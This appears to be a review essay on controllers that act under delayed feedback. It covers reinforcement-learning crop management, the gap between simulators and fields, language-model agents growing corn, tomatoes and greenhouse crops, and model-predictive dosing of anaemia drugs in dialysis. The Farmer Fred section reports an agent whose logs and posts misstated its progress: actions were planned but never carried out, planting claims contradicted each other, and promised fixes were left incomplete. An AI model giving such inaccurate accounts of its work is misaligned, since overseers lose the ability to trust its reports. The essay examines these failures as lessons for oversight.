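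RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in *RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards* (2019), moves the reward back to the time of the action. At every step, a neural network with a memory predicts the final return from the season so far. The reward for each step is the change in that prediction, with a correction at the end so that the total matches the true return. If the predicted yield rises by 300 kg after an irrigation in July, the controller receives the value of 300 kg that day. But the prediction also changes with the weather, so the reward for irrigating on a rainy afternoon includes the effect of the rain. That error averages out over many seasons. A network trained mostly on high fertiliser doses on good soils would make a more persistent error, because it could attribute the effect of the soil to the fertiliser.

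A cruder method is to reward something the controller can influence within days. *NDRL* (2025), on cotton, uses intermediate rewards based on water and nitrogen stress. This gives quick feedback, but it rewards avoiding stress even where mild stress is harmless or useful, and cotton with plenty of water can put its growth into leaves instead of bolls. Ding (2023), in *Optimizing Irrigation Efficiency using Deep Reinforcement Learning in the Field*, drops yield from the reward. The controller waters almond trees every night and gets a higher reward the less water it uses, provided soil moisture stays between two limits taken from a manual. This removes most of the delay, but the results then depend on the limits being right for that orchard.

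### Results inside the simulator

Solow and colleagues built WOFOSTGym to simulate 23 annual crops and two perennial ones, pear and jujube. They trained three standard algorithms and compared them with a schedule that alternates nitrogen and water. On one season of wheat, the learned policies did much better than the schedule but fell short of the yield possible with unlimited nutrients. On three seasons of jujube, none matched the schedule. A fruit tree's seasons depend on each other, which makes credit assignment harder, and standard algorithms apparently don't handle this well yet.

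The same paper also tested how well a penalty keeps a controller within a rule. It used PPO to train controllers to grow simulated potatoes, and deducted 10,000 from their reward whenever fertiliser washed off the surface. Controllers that could observe rainfall and surface nitrogen caused fewer days of runoff than controllers that couldn't, but even they caused some despite the large penalty.

Most of these experiments give the controller its measurements for free, but Baja and colleagues charged for them. Each week their wheat controller chose a nitrogen dose, up to a total of 200 kg per hectare over the season, and which measurements to buy. Under realistic prices, leaf area and soil moisture cost the equivalent of 5 kg of wheat each, soil nitrogen and nitrogen uptake 20 kg each, and biomass 25 kg. The controller could also buy a random number for 10 kg, which tested whether it would learn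 to ignore useless information. The team trained the controller on the odd years from 1990, tested it on the even years, and repeated everything ten times.

| Policy | Measurements per season | Median yield (t/ha) | Interquartile range (t/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, free measurements | 144 | 7.86 | 0.97 |
| Learned, every measurement costs 10 kg | 11 | 7.59 | 1.17 |
| Learned, realistic prices | 12 | 7.46 | 1.09 |
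| Learned, every measurement costs 60 kg | 0.3 | 6.63 | 4.35 |
| Three fixed doses | 0 | 7.30 | 1.09 |

At realistic prices the controller bought mostly the two cheap measurements, started close to flowering, and seldom paid for the random number. This was sensible but gained little. Its median yield was 160 kg per hectare above that of the fixed doses, but its measurements cost the equivalent of about 77 kg, leaving a gain of roughly 80 kg, or 1%, before the charge for each trip to the field. The learned policy that could hardly afford to measure did worse than the fixed schedule, and its yields varied four times as much. For a farm without good sensors, three doses on fixed dates may be the safer choice.

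Yang studied how wrong sensor readings affect controllers. Temperature errors of up to 2°C lowered a standard PPO controller's score by 11.9%, rainfall errors of 10% lowered it by 7.1%, and small soil moisture errors lowered it by less than 1%. Yang then trained a controller for 2,000 simulated seasons, with no sensor noise for the first 800, gradually increasing noise until season 1,200, and full noise after that. With errors in both temperature and rainfall, this controller kept 94.4% of its score, while standard PPO kept 80.0%.

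It's hard to tell how much of this came from the noise schedule, because the new controller also had a language model to encode the state and a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. Yang gives the same score, 1,120, for removing the noise schedule and for removing the exploration bonus, and attributes the same 25.7% improvement to better-targeted noise in one place and to better exploration in another. In a second scenario, in Zaragoza, the controller scored 3.7% below an earlier method. All the robustness tests put errors in the controller's observations but left the equations for maize growth unchanged. The 94.4% is therefore evidence about faulty thermometers and rain gauges, and little evidence about whether the crop model is right.

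### Where crop models and fields differ

Crop models leave out some causes of yield loss, which contributes to the sim-to-real gap. Baja and colleagues assume a field without pests or diseases, and list both among the things that current crop models usually don't simulate. Wheat given a lot of nitrogen grows a dense canopy that is more prone to mildew and more likely to fall over, so a model without these losses overstates the benefit of high doses and biases fertiliser policies towards them.

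Soil properties are uncertain even when the model includes them. Suppose the model assumes the root zone holds 150 mm of usable water, but it really holds 100 mm. If the crop uses 6 mm a day, the root zone runs dry after 17 days instead of 25, so a policy that waters every three weeks works in the simulator but fails in the field. The amount of nitrogen in the soil at the start of the season also matters. Baja and colleagues randomised it each season because the controller could otherwise have memorised a fixed starting level and stopped measuring. In their simulations, 200 kg of nitrogen applied at random over the season gave a median yield of only 0.65 tonnes. I would not expect real wheat to do so badly. The low yield may be partly because the simulated soil usually started with very little nitrogen.

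Crop models need separate parameters for each cultivar, or bred variety, of a crop. Solow and colleagues fitted seven parameters for the timing of growth stages in each of 32 grape cultivars, using 6 to 15 years of records per cultivar. In the ten cultivars for which they report errors, the combined error over three stages averaged 15.6 days, compared with 17.3 for an earlier method. For Chardonnay, the error rose from 15.6 days to 19.1. The average error for veraison, when the grapes change colour, was still about a week. A controller that times irrigation by growth stage would inherit these errors.

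Crop models also disagree. Asseng and colleagues compared 27 wheat models in *Uncertainty in simulating wheat yields under climate change* (2013). Individual models could reproduce measured yields quite well when given enough information about a site, but their predictions diverged under a changed climate. The choice of crop model then contributed more to the uncertainty than the choice of climate model. Bassu and colleagues found considerable differences among 23 maize models in *How do various maize crop models vary in their responses to climate change factors?* (2014), although the average of several models came close to the measured yields.

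These comparisons varied the climate, but the same worry applies to management. Developers calibrate a crop model on fields that farmers or researchers managed in fairly ordinary ways. A learning controller searches for whatever schedule scores best, including ones nobody has tried. The 19,920 kg of nitrogen is an extreme example. A good fit to ordinary fields is weak evidence that the model predicts the results of such schedules accurately.

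The nearest thing to a direct test on learned policies is *AgriManager* (Gui, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which moved policies between DSSAT, WOFOST and a third crop model, Cycles. The policies were small language models further trained by reinforcement learning. On a scale where never applying anything scores 0 and following standard agronomic rules scores 1, a policy trained in DSSAT scored 2.13 in WOFOST and one trained in Cycles scored 1.94, while the same language model with no crop training scored 2.33. Both imported policies also did worse than the untrained model in Cycles. The two policies moved into DSSAT did better than the untrained model, but only because it never produced a valid action there.

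So practice in the wrong simulator did harm in four of six cases. Gui and colleagues point out that the sites, measurements, available actions and units changed along with the crop model, so the growth equations are only one possible cause. Moving from a simulator to a farm also usually changes several of these at once.

### Training across many simulated settings

The usual remedy is domain randomisation, in which the developer varies the simulator during training so that the controller has to learn a policy that works across many versions of it. WOFOSTGym can add small random errors to the crop model's parameters, mix different crops and soils, or draw on many years of historical weather. If the real field resembles one of these versions, or lies between several, the policy has a reasonable chance of working there.

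However, variety makes learning harder. Gui and colleagues trained an ordinary PPO network on 4, 8 or 16 crops at once in WOFOST. On average it did worse than never fertilising or watering, even on crops it had trained on. Yang reports that with noise from the start, three of five training runs failed to settle on a stable policy, while none failed when the noise was added later.

Developers also can't rely on randomisation to cover a process that every version of the model omits. In a made-up example, N kilograms of nitrogen per hectare add 40N − 0.0875N² kilograms of grain, and each kilogram of nitrogen costs as much as five kilograms of grain. The best dose is 200 kg. If the developer varies the 40 evenly between 32 and 48, a controller that has to choose one dose for all these fields still does best with 200 kg, because the average is unchanged. But if mildew, which the model omits, destroys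 seven kilograms of grain on the real farm for every kilogram of nitrogen, the best dose there is 160 kg, and the trained policy loses the equivalent of 140 kg of grain per hectare. Widening the range to between 20 and 60 wouldn't reduce this loss, because the average would still be 40.

A controller that could measure the response early might adjust to mildew by luck, because in this example mildew lowers the response from 40 to 33, which is inside the range the controller trained on. But mildew does much of its damage after the farmer has applied the nitrogen, so early measurements would look normal. To learn that a dense canopy is risky, the controller needs some simulated seasons in which dense canopies become diseased.

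Updating the model with field data has a similar weakness. In *Interoperable agricultural digital twins with reinforcement learning intelligence*, Kallenberg, Baja and colleagues refit a WOFOST twin during the season to observations of leaf area and growth stage. The fit adjusts four parameters: two that set the timing of flowering and maturity, the crop's starting weight and the lifespan of its leaves. If a fungus thins the canopy, the fit can account for the loss only by changing these parameters, perhaps by shortening the leaves' lifespan. The twin would then match the observed leaf area but misattribute the loss, and the controller would fertilise a sick crop as if it were a healthy one with short-lived leaves.

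### Trials in real fields

Few field trials have tested learned crop policies, and even fewer have measured the harvest. The trials that report higher yields tend to cover one season and a few plots, which is too little data to distinguish a modest gain from chance.

Ding tested the almond controller on six trees for 15 days. Training it in a real orchard would have taken 384 years at one decision a day, so it learned in a soil-water simulator calibrated on two months of moisture data from those trees. In the trial it used up to 9.52% less water than a standard method that replaces the moisture lost since the last irrigation, and Ding reports no harm to the trees. The trial was too short to measure the effect on the almond crop.

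As a safeguard, software predicted the resulting soil moisture before each irrigation, and the standard method took over if the prediction fell outside the limits. This protects the trees from odd choices by the neural network, but less well from errors in the soil model, because the safeguard uses the same model that trained the controller. If the simulated soil drains too slowly, for example, the controller will water too little and the safeguard will approve it. A separate check against the moisture sensors the next day would catch this soon enough.

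Other projects stopped before field trials. Clemson University planned a learned irrigation scheduler for a seven-acre site in South Carolina. The project's final report, SARE's *PRECISION*, includes good forecasts of soil moisture up to 12 hours ahead but no field test of an irrigation policy.

The largest deployment is a pair of pilots that Kallenberg and colleagues began in the 2025 growing season. In Lithuania, controllers advised on nitrogen for 90 hectares of winter wheat, divided into 24 subfields, each with its own digital twin. Baja, Kallenberg and colleagues had trained the nitrogen agent in simulation to use nitrogen efficiently, with a reward for balancing the nitrogen going in against the nitrogen leaving in the grain. It could recommend only two applications per season, and the farmer had to approve each one. It advised 40 kg per hectare in early March and 70 kg in early April.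 Local agronomists advised the same total, split into 30 and 80 kg, at slightly different times.

In Spain, a second controller advised on fungicide against apple scab in a 130-hectare orchard. It recommended seven sprays, the same number as the manager applied, with a marginally higher total dose and a slightly lower estimated risk of infection. A tractor-mounted camera also looked for symptoms, and either system could trigger a spray. This gives some protection if the disease model misses an outbreak, but only once symptoms are visible.

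The controllers' close agreement with local experts is reassuring about safety, since a controller with a badly wrong model would probably have recommended something strange. It also means the pilots were a weak test of whether the controllers are any better than the experts. Kallenberg and colleagues estimated the effects on the crops with their models and report no measured yields. Even a proper trial, with 12 subfields following the controller and 12 following the agronomists, could reliably detect in one season only a yield difference larger than the normal spread between subfields. Moving 10 kg of nitrogen from April to March is unlikely to cause a difference that large.

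## Language-model agents managing a growing season

A policy trained by reinforcement learning outputs an action, such as applying 40 kg of nitrogen, without explaining it. A controller built around a language model can explain its choices in ordinary language. Typically, software calls the model at set times and gives it the latest measurements, messages and notes. The model replies with a decision and a rationale, other software carries out the decision, and the exchange goes into a log. The log makes process oversight easier because a farmer can read it in June, before the yield is known in September.

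Language models pick up some agronomy from their training text. That may be why a model not trained for the task did better than policies imported from other crop models in two of the three simulators that Gui and colleagues used. Most tests of language-model agents take place in simulators. *Agri-SCHOLAR* (2026), for example, evaluates maize advice over 11 simulated seasons in each of two South Asian regions. Two recent projects put an agent in charge of real plants, one in a cornfield in Iowa and the other with a single tomato plant in Idaho.

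### Farmer Fred and the unanswered email

Farmer Fred is an agent based on Anthropic's language model Claude. Xu (2026) reports in *Can AI Grow Corn?* that the agent came out of a discussion between the entrepreneur Seth Goldstein and the investor Fred Wilson, who doubted that AI could affect the physical world. The project, Proof of Corn, aimed to sell 80-day sweet corn at a New York market by 2 August 2026. Fred worked mainly by email, with no tractor or irrigation valve to control, and relied on people such as Dan Nelson, who works his family's farm in Iowa, to do the planting. The project's website described Fred as fully autonomous, but Fred told Xu that Goldstein and the Nelsons were the real authorities.

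Fred ran a check several times a day and published the result in a public log. Between 4 and 16 June it completed about 40 checks, and nearly all of them gave priority to the same email from Nelson, whose subject line announced that planting was complete and asked about the status of the monitoring equipment. The checks list about 140 planned actions, yet every check ends with "Executed: none". A need for approval explains little of this, since only six checks asked for it. Fred had 12 pending tasks on 8 June and 13 on 16 June.

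An overseer could have found this fault within a day by comparing the number of planned actions with the number carried out. Another part of the software may have replied to Nelson without recording it, but in that case the log was wrong, which is also a reason to step in.

Fred described the problem fairly well in its written reasoning. On 11 June it proposed taking the "persistent coordination failure" to the project's governance council, and on 13 June it wrote that its own repeated decisions weren't resolving the issue. In the checks that followed, it planned much the same actions again. Someone who read only the rationales might have concluded that Fred was resolving the problem. Similarly, after Xu found a private email address on Fred's website, Fred promised three times to remove it, but traces of it remained.

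Fred also lost track of how long the query had been open. On 5 June it put the delay at 14 days, on 8 June at three days, and on 12 June at more than eight. On 14 June it dated the query to 9 June. Whenever Fred quoted the subject line, it was the same, so Nelson may have sent only one email, which the software kept presenting as new. The log doesn't show whether this happened, but checking the inbox would have settled it.

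The most serious contradiction was over whether the corn had been planted. The checks treated planting as finished on 22 May, but all six of Fred's posts on X between 4 and 14 June described it as still to come. On 12 June, a check and a post appeared 11 seconds apart. The check put the corn three weeks past planting, while the post described seeds waiting in a truck. The posts were also inconsistent about soil temperature, which they gave as 65°F on 8 June, but on 12 June they said Fred was still waiting for the soil to reach 60°F. They also described Fred, which is software, as walking the plot every morning. The process that wrote the posts probably had no access to the planting date.

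The two versions imply different harvest dates. Eighty-day corn planted on 22 May would be ready around 10 August, while corn planted after 14 June would not be ready until September. Both dates fall after the planned sale on 2 August, so an overseer could have known in June that the schedule had slipped, even without knowing which version was true.

A contradiction shows that at least one statement is false, but not which one. The evidence in the log for planting on 22 May is Nelson's email. Xu's profile also reports that the seeds were planted, but it seems to draw largely on Fred's website and emails, so it isn't strong independent confirmation. On 9 June, Fred estimated that the corn should be emerging. A photograph of the field that week would have been better evidence than anything in the log.

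The project doesn't appear to have published a harvest result, four months after the planned sale. Xu's profile came out in November, but Xu wrote it in the spring. It is therefore unknown whether Fred's inaction did any harm. Corn in Iowa can grow on rain and a competent farmer's attention, so the crop may have done well with no help from the agent. Either a good or a bad harvest would have been weak evidence about Fred's management, and the June log is probably more informative.

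### One tomato plant for 100 days

Claude had much more direct control over a tomato plant called Sol, which Martin DeVido, a developer in Boise, Idaho, kept in an indoor grow tent. Semafor reported in May 2026 that DeVido plants the seedlings and the AI system decides how much to water them. *Sol, the tomato grown by an AI* dates the experiment from 24 November 2025 to 4 March 2026. Claude had a camera, and every 15 to 30 minutes it read the air temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide, soil moisture and the difference between air and leaf temperature. It then decided whether to run the lamp, heat mat, two fans, humidifier and water pump. It usually gave the plant 200 ml of water at a time.

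At that pace, Claude made between 4,800 and 9,600 decisions in 100 days. It could observe the effects of most of them quickly, because soil moisture responds to watering within minutes or hours and a wilting plant is visible on camera. Only the fruit, six to eight ripe tomatoes, came late.

Sensor readings from 100 days would far exceed the amount of text a language model can read at once. DeVido, posting as d33v33d0, describes the solution in *CLAUDE + SOL*. At the end of each cycle, Claude called a "sleep" tool to set the time until the next cycle and summarise what it had observed and done. The software then deleted the cycle's details from Claude's working memory and kept the summary. At 50 words each, 4,800 summaries would still come to 240,000 words, so a run of this length probably needs a second round of condensing.

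This design can hide equipment faults from an overseer. Suppose the pump clogs, but Claude records in its summary that it gave 200 ml of water. In the next cycle, Claude sees a record of watering and a dry probe reading, and it may conclude that the probe is faulty. An overseer who has only the summaries can't tell a broken pump from a broken probe. A separate log of raw readings and pump flow would show the same day which one had failed.

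The most serious failure was in the hardware. *Sol, the tomato grown by an AI* attributes it to an error in the microcontroller, the small computer connected to the devices, and dates it to day 34. Anthropic's *Claude and Sol the trophy tomato* (2026), a notice for a talk by DeVido, calls it the "Day-30 crash". When Claude came back online, every device was off and the plant was wilting in the dark. Claude switched on the lamp, the heat mat and a fan and gave the plant emergency water, and the leaves recovered.

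Claude later wrote that the plant had survived 14 hours of darkness. With a cycle every 30 minutes, that is 28 missing log entries. An alarm set to go off after two missed entries could have alerted someone about an hour into the outage. For a controller that acts this often, a gap in the log is one of the clearest warnings, and spotting it requires no expertise in growing plants. The talk notice mentions a "guardian daemon" for recovery, a background program that watches for failures. It is unclear whether this program was running before the crash or DeVido added it afterwards. It is also unclear what restarted the system, which matters for the claim that no human intervened.

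The experiment shows that a language model can keep a plant alive in a tent for 100 days, with help from a recovery system. It is much weaker evidence that Claude's decisions were good, because there was no second plant for comparison. A lamp on a timer and a pump triggered by dry soil might have produced as many tomatoes. A tent also keeps out wind and most pests, and its devices act within minutes.

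DeVido's company, AutonCorp, has since put eight growing pods into the field for repeated experiments and comparisons between conditions. That would help, but eight is still a small number. Comparing four plants under Claude with four under a timer would reliably detect only a difference of about twice the standard deviation between plants, by the formula used for the greenhouse compartments. If single plants typically vary by 15%, the yields would have to differ by around 30%.

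### Soybeans with and without expert knowledge

The faults in the corn and tomato projects were visible as actions that never happened, statements that conflicted, or entries that stopped. An agent can also carry out every step of a coherent plan that is wrong for the site. *Full-Season Agent Evaluation in Soybean Farm Operations under Real-World Agricultural Process Dynamics*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gives an idea of how much such a plan can reduce yield. It tested nine agent methods on work from a soybean research farm at three levels of difficulty: single tasks, chains of tasks, and full seasons up to harvest. Agents running a full season ended 34% below the yield of the human benchmark without knowledge supplied by human experts, and 7% below with it.

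The full-season soybean yields behind these percentages probably come from process models rather than harvests, although the abstract describes a preliminary field study. The test environment combines these models with the farm's sensors, machinery workflows and historical records. Testing nine methods in the field, each with and without expert knowledge, would take at least 18 plots without repetition. If the yields are simulated, the 34% and 7% are subject to the same sim-to-real gap as the learned fertiliser policies.

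Taken at face value, the results show that expert knowledge closed about four-fifths of the yield gap. A second language model playing the agricultural expert also recovered some yield, though less than human experts did. This suggests that an overseer with local knowledge should supply it before planting, when it can still change the plan, rather than save it for a review of the log.

The study also measured whether agents got the whole sequence of steps right, and both this measure and yield fell as the tasks grew longer. Some decline is expected, because an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time has only a 55% chance of getting 30 steps in a row right. An overseer can check steps during the season, so the number of correct steps could serve as a proxy for yield. But the decline in both measures on longer tasks doesn't show that full-season runs with more correct steps also yield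 more, since a missed fertiliser application might reduce yield greatly while a misfiled record might not affect it.

Yields alone would reveal a 34% shortfall in about two seasons, but a 7% shortfall would take about 37. These estimates use the formula from the watering example and assume that the yearly difference between agent and expert has a standard deviation of 15% of the average yield. An agent that has received good advice could therefore underperform slightly for decades before the harvest records showed it.

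### Reasonable explanations for weaker plans

In *SlowLab*, Ding and Feng (2026) tested more directly what an overseer can learn from a season's records. They gave three low-cost language models four simulated greenhouse compartments for a year. Before each crop, the model chose six settings, including day and night temperature and hours of lamp light, and had to keep them for 180 days unless it discarded the crop. At the end of the year, it recommended one set of settings, which Ding and Feng scored in weather years it hadn't seen. They repeated this on 48 simulated sites that differed in crop variety, building and prices.

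| Method | Profit margin of the recommended settings (€ per m² per crop) |
|---|---|
| Numerical optimiser | 33.62 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 29.62 |
| Standard grower setting, no experiments | 29.34 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 28.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.02 |

After a year of experiments, the language models ended up close to a standard setting that needed no experiments. They finished 12% to 17% (3.99 to 5.60 euros) below the optimiser. The comparison favours the optimiser, which started from the standard grower setting and used a statistical model fitted to data from other simulated sites, while the language models had neither. Stronger language models might also do better.

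The agents' explanations would not have alarmed a reviewer. On day 150 of one run, DeepSeek decided to let its crops finish so that it would get their totals, which is sensible because stopping a crop forfeits its revenue. But the decision was part of a wider pattern. In at least 94% of the runs where the models could read the sensors, they planted everything at once and waited, so nothing they measured during the first crop could influence the next planting.

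Planting in stages might not have helped, since the optimiser did so and also gained nothing from mid-season readings. Access to the readings lowered the four methods' results by 0.30 to 0.76 euros per square metre, though none of these differences was statistically significant. One likely reason is that the readings were too weak a guide to the final result. On development data, the tool that forecast a running crop's margin had an error of 5.8 euros per square metre on day 90, larger than the whole gap between the optimiser and the worst language model. An overseer using the same tool halfway through the crop could not reliably have told a typical language-model plan from a better one.

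The models' recommended settings were visible from the start. They used less lamp light than the optimiser's (78 to 91 kilowatt-hours per square metre per crop, against 116) and more heat (147 to 160, against 95). An experienced grower might have questioned this, given how much extra light raised profit in the simulated 2020 cherry-tomato season. However, MuGrow's low yield per unit of light in 2024 is a reason for caution.

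Whether the plans were poor also depended on the building. When Ding and Feng raised the simulated heat exchange through the side walls on 16 sites, two models' shortfalls shrank to 2.19 and 0.90 euros, and MiMo beat the optimiser by 0.30 euros. An overseer therefore needs measurements of that heat exchange, as well as the log of settings and reasons, to judge a plan. The simulator may also get the heat exchange wrong, since it failed a check against outside data on temperature and humidity.

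Ding and Feng also tested whether reviewing the evidence again would produce better recommendations. They gave the final records of 64 runs to all three language models and to the optimiser's own selection method. None improved significantly on the original recommendations. On the language models' records, even the optimiser's method gained at most 1.67 euros on average. The main problem was probably which settings the agents had tried, and a review can't supply results for settings they didn't try. An overseer who wants to see how another plan would perform has to assign it a few fields or a compartment before planting. Reviewers' judgements can be even less reliable if developers have trained the agent to win reviewers' approval, since it may have learned to write more persuasive explanations.

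Logs are more useful once someone knows which fault to look for. Partway through the study, Ding and Feng discovered that their software had been passing the greenhouse settings to the forecasting tool and the optimiser in the wrong order. The mistake roughly doubled the tool's error on development data, from 5.8 to 12.6 euros per square metre, and lowered the optimiser's final score by about 2.50 euros. Because they had stored every message, they could search 288 language-model records, identify the 26 runs that had received a bad forecast, and restart each from the point of the error. A farmer could use the same kind of search to find which fields a fault had affected, but could not rerun the season.

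## Software that doses anaemia drugs for dialysis patients

A doctor treating anaemia in a dialysis patient gets some feedback much sooner than a farmer waiting for a harvest. Failing kidneys make too little erythropoietin, the hormone that stimulates bone marrow to produce red blood cells. Most patients on haemodialysis (cleaning of the blood by a machine, usually three times a week) therefore take an erythropoiesis-stimulating agent, or ESA, a drug that has the same effect. Within weeks, a blood test shows whether a dose has raised haemoglobin, the protein in red cells that carries oxygen.

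Haemoglobin, however, is a proxy for what patients care about, which is feeling well, staying out of hospital, and avoiding strokes and early death. A difference in strokes or deaths between two dosing methods can take years to show. Dosing software has become fairly good at steadying haemoglobin, but the evidence that this helps patients is much weaker.

### Two weeks in the marrow, then months in the blood

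A red cell spends about 15 days developing in the marrow, where routine blood tests can't count it. *Optimal EPO dosing in hemodialysis patients using a non-linear model predictive control* (Rogg, Fuertinger and colleagues, 2019) uses a model in which an ESA acts mainly by keeping more cells alive between their third and eighth days of development. The extra cells therefore reach the blood roughly one to two weeks after the dose.

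Red cells live for about 120 days in healthy people and 38 to 116 days in haemodialysis patients. A doctor who has given too much of the drug can't remove the extra cells and has to wait for them to die. For this reason, Rogg and colleagues aim for 10.5 grams of haemoglobin per decilitre of blood (g/dl), near the bottom of their target range of 10 to 12.

The kidney-guideline organisation KDIGO (2026) advises doctors to measure haemoglobin every two to four weeks after a dose change, and to avoid a rise of more than 1 g/dl in that time. It also advises against changing the dose more than once every four weeks.

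### How a dosing rule makes haemoglobin swing

Many clinics use a written protocol that raises the dose when haemoglobin is low and cuts it when haemoglobin is high. A typical protocol doesn't explicitly account for how strongly the individual patient responds, according to *Individualized anemia management in a dialysis facility*. If it also doesn't account for earlier doses that have yet to take full effect, it can cause the haemoglobin swings it is supposed to correct.

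Take a made-up patient whose haemoglobin follows this rule:

next month's haemoglobin = 0.6 × this month's haemoglobin + 2.4 + 0.02 × last month's dose.

The 0.6 is the share of red cells that survive a month if they live for about 60 days. The 2.4 comes from the patient's own erythropoietin, which by itself would hold haemoglobin at only 6 g/dl. The dose is in micrograms, and 90 micrograms a month keeps haemoglobin at 10.5. The patient has been steady at 9.0 on 60 micrograms.

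The simple rule in the table raises the dose by 25% if haemoglobin is below 10 g/dl and cuts it by 25% if it is above 11. The predictive rule uses the equation to predict the effect of the previous dose, then sets a dose that moves haemoglobin towards 10.5 by no more than 1 g/dl a month.

| Month | Simple rule: haemoglobin (g/dl) | Simple rule: dose (µg) | Predictive rule: haemoglobin (g/dl) | Predictive rule: dose (µg) |
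|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 75 | 9.0 | 110 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 94 | 9.0 | 105 |
| 3 | 9.3 | 118 | 10.0 | 90 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 148 | 10.5 | 90 |
| 5 | 10.7 | 148 | 10.5 | 90 |
| 6 | 11.8 | 111 | 10.5 | 90 |
| 7 | 12.4 | 83 | 10.5 | 90 |
| 8 | 12.1 | 62 | 10.5 | 90 |
| 9 | 11.3 | 47 | 10.5 | 90 |
| 10 | 10.4 | 47 | 10.5 | 90 |
| 11 | 9.6 | 59 | 10.5 | 90 |
| 12 | 9.1 | 74 | 10.5 | 90 |

In month 2 haemoglobin is still 9.0, because the first increase hasn't reached the blood, so the simple rule raises the dose again. By month 4 the dose is 64% higher than the patient needs. Haemoglobin then overshoots, the rule cuts the dose too far for the same reason, and after a year the patient is almost back at the start. Haemoglobin averages about 10.4 over the year, a figure that would not show these swings.

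The example exaggerates the marrow delay. If half of each dose's effect came a month earlier, haemoglobin under the same rule would overshoot to about 11.3, dip slightly below 10 and gradually settle. So whether the swings persist depends on the patient as well as the rule.

Jörg, Fuertinger and Kotanko (2023), in *Mechanisms of hemoglobin cycling in anemia patients treated with erythropoiesis-stimulating agents*, derive an approximate condition for swings that sustain themselves:

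μ′c₀ / (στ_int²) > ln 2 / (τ T_ESA T_RBC).

On the left, μ′ is how strongly the patient responds to a small change in drug level, c₀ is the size of a dose step, σ is half the width of the target range, and τ_int is the time between dose changes. On the right, τ is the marrow delay, T_ESA is the drug's half-life, and T_RBC is the lifespan of red cells. Strong responses, large steps, narrow targets and long marrow delays all make swings more likely. Doubling the time between dose changes cuts the left side to a quarter of its value. In the paper's simulations, a patient with three times the usual response had persistent swings when the dose could change every two weeks, but not when it could change every four.

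This supports KDIGO's advice to wait between dose changes, but waiting also delays reaching the target. If the simple rule in the table changed the dose only every third month, haemoglobin would reach the target in month 6 and stay there, compared with month 3 under the predictive rule.

Jörg and colleagues also examined 1,134 patient records. In patients with more swings, haemoglobin tended to be high when doses were low (average correlation about −0.5), as their model predicts. This supports the model but doesn't prove it, because any protocol that cuts doses at high haemoglobin would produce some negative correlation. They acknowledge that a bleed or an infection could have caused any particular swing.

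A more capable system doesn't help if it follows the same kind of rule. *A deterministic large language model (LLM) framework*, published in December 2025, proposes using a language model to support anaemia dosing that follows a protocol. If the protocol ignores the effects still to come from earlier doses, following it perfectly would still produce the swings in haemoglobin.

### Model predictive control and the patient's digital twin

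The predictive rule in the table is a small example of model predictive control. The controller uses a model to simulate many possible series of future doses, picks the best series and gives only its first dose. It repeats the calculation after the next measurement, so it can respond to a bleed or missed dose that it couldn't have predicted.

Rogg and colleagues choose doses that minimise a cost of roughly this form:

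w₁ × (sum of squared doses) + w₂ × (squared distance of the red-cell count from its target, added up over time).

A larger w₁ reduces drug use but can leave haemoglobin too low. The controller has to predict far enough ahead to include the effect of today's dose. Four weeks was enough when doses could change daily, but it needed eight when they could change only every four weeks.

One simulation shows how the controller differs from a rule based only on current haemoglobin. In the simulation, the pump mistakenly gave a patient the maximum dose for five days. The controller stopped the drug, then briefly restarted it at the maximum before returning to a normal dose. The restart offset the drop in new cells that the drug-free days would otherwise have caused about two weeks later.

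These tests were easy in that the simulated patient followed the controller's own model exactly and every haemoglobin measurement was perfect. The controller also gave the drug continuously through a pump that doesn't exist in practice. The simulations show that the calculation can handle the delay, but they don't measure how differently the controller would perform with real patients.

In clinical use, the model has to fit each patient. The software later tested in a trial builds what its developers call a patient avatar from sex, height, recent weights, haemoglobin readings and past ESA doses. The software estimates quantities that doctors don't normally measure, such as the lifespan of the patient's red cells, and updates these estimates as new readings arrive. The avatar's predictions also determine the next recommended dose, so it is a digital twin with the two-way link that the 2020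 greenhouse twin lacked.

Such a twin can still fit the data for the wrong reason. Rogg and colleagues do not explicitly model iron deficiency, so an iron-deficient patient may look like one with a weak marrow response. The controller would then recommend more drug when the patient needs iron. In *Erythropoiesis-stimulating agent hyporesponsiveness in chronic kidney disease*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn that continually raising the dose in poor responders may bring little benefit and increase the risk of clots and heart disease. A doctor who sees the recommended dose climbing can order iron and inflammation tests long before any such harm occurs.

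### A randomised pilot with 96 patients

Trials of predictive dosing date back to at least 2010, when Brier, Gaweda and colleagues published *Randomized Trial of Model Predictive Control for Improved Anemia Management*. They predicted haemoglobin with an artificial neural network, which requires data from many patients, whereas the newer avatar needs only one patient's own records. *The Efficacy and Safety of a Personalized Protocol* describes another randomised trial, in which individualised dosing reduced swings in haemoglobin among 62 patients over more than a year.

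*Effects of Individualized Anemia Therapy on Hemoglobin Stability* (Fuertinger, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of the avatar software. The researchers randomly assigned 96 patients at five US clinics to the software or to the clinics' usual protocol for 26 weeks. Both groups had the same narrow haemoglobin target of 10 to 11 g/dl. The software recommended a dose every two weeks, and clinic staff decided whether to follow it.

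| Median per patient, except where noted | Software | Usual protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin readings in target | 47% | 38% |
| Share of patients with fluctuating haemoglobin | 45% | 82% |
| Average haemoglobin (g/dl) | 10.4 | 10.7 |
| Standard deviation of haemoglobin (g/dl) | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| ESA dose (µg per 30 days) | 69 | 91 |

The increase in the share of readings within target was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 16 percentage points. More than half the readings were still outside the target, but the target was hard to hit. If measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.4 g/dl, as in Jörg and colleagues' reference patient, about a fifth of readings would fall outside the target even if true haemoglobin stayed at 10.5 g/dl.

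The drug saving of about 25% is less certain. The confidence interval ran from 67 micrograms less to 5 micrograms more, and the difference was significant only after dividing each dose by body weight. Part of the saving probably came from keeping haemoglobin slightly lower. In the monthly equation above, holding it at 10.4 instead of 10.7 takes about 6% less drug, so most of the 25% would have to come from something else, such as better timing or chance.

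Fuertinger and colleagues recruited only patients whose haemoglobin had been unstable, about 59% of those on this drug at the five clinics. The benefit for stable patients is probably smaller. Staff knew which patients were in the software group. Diabetes was more common in the comparison group (68%) than in the software group (45%), but adjusting for it barely changed the main result.

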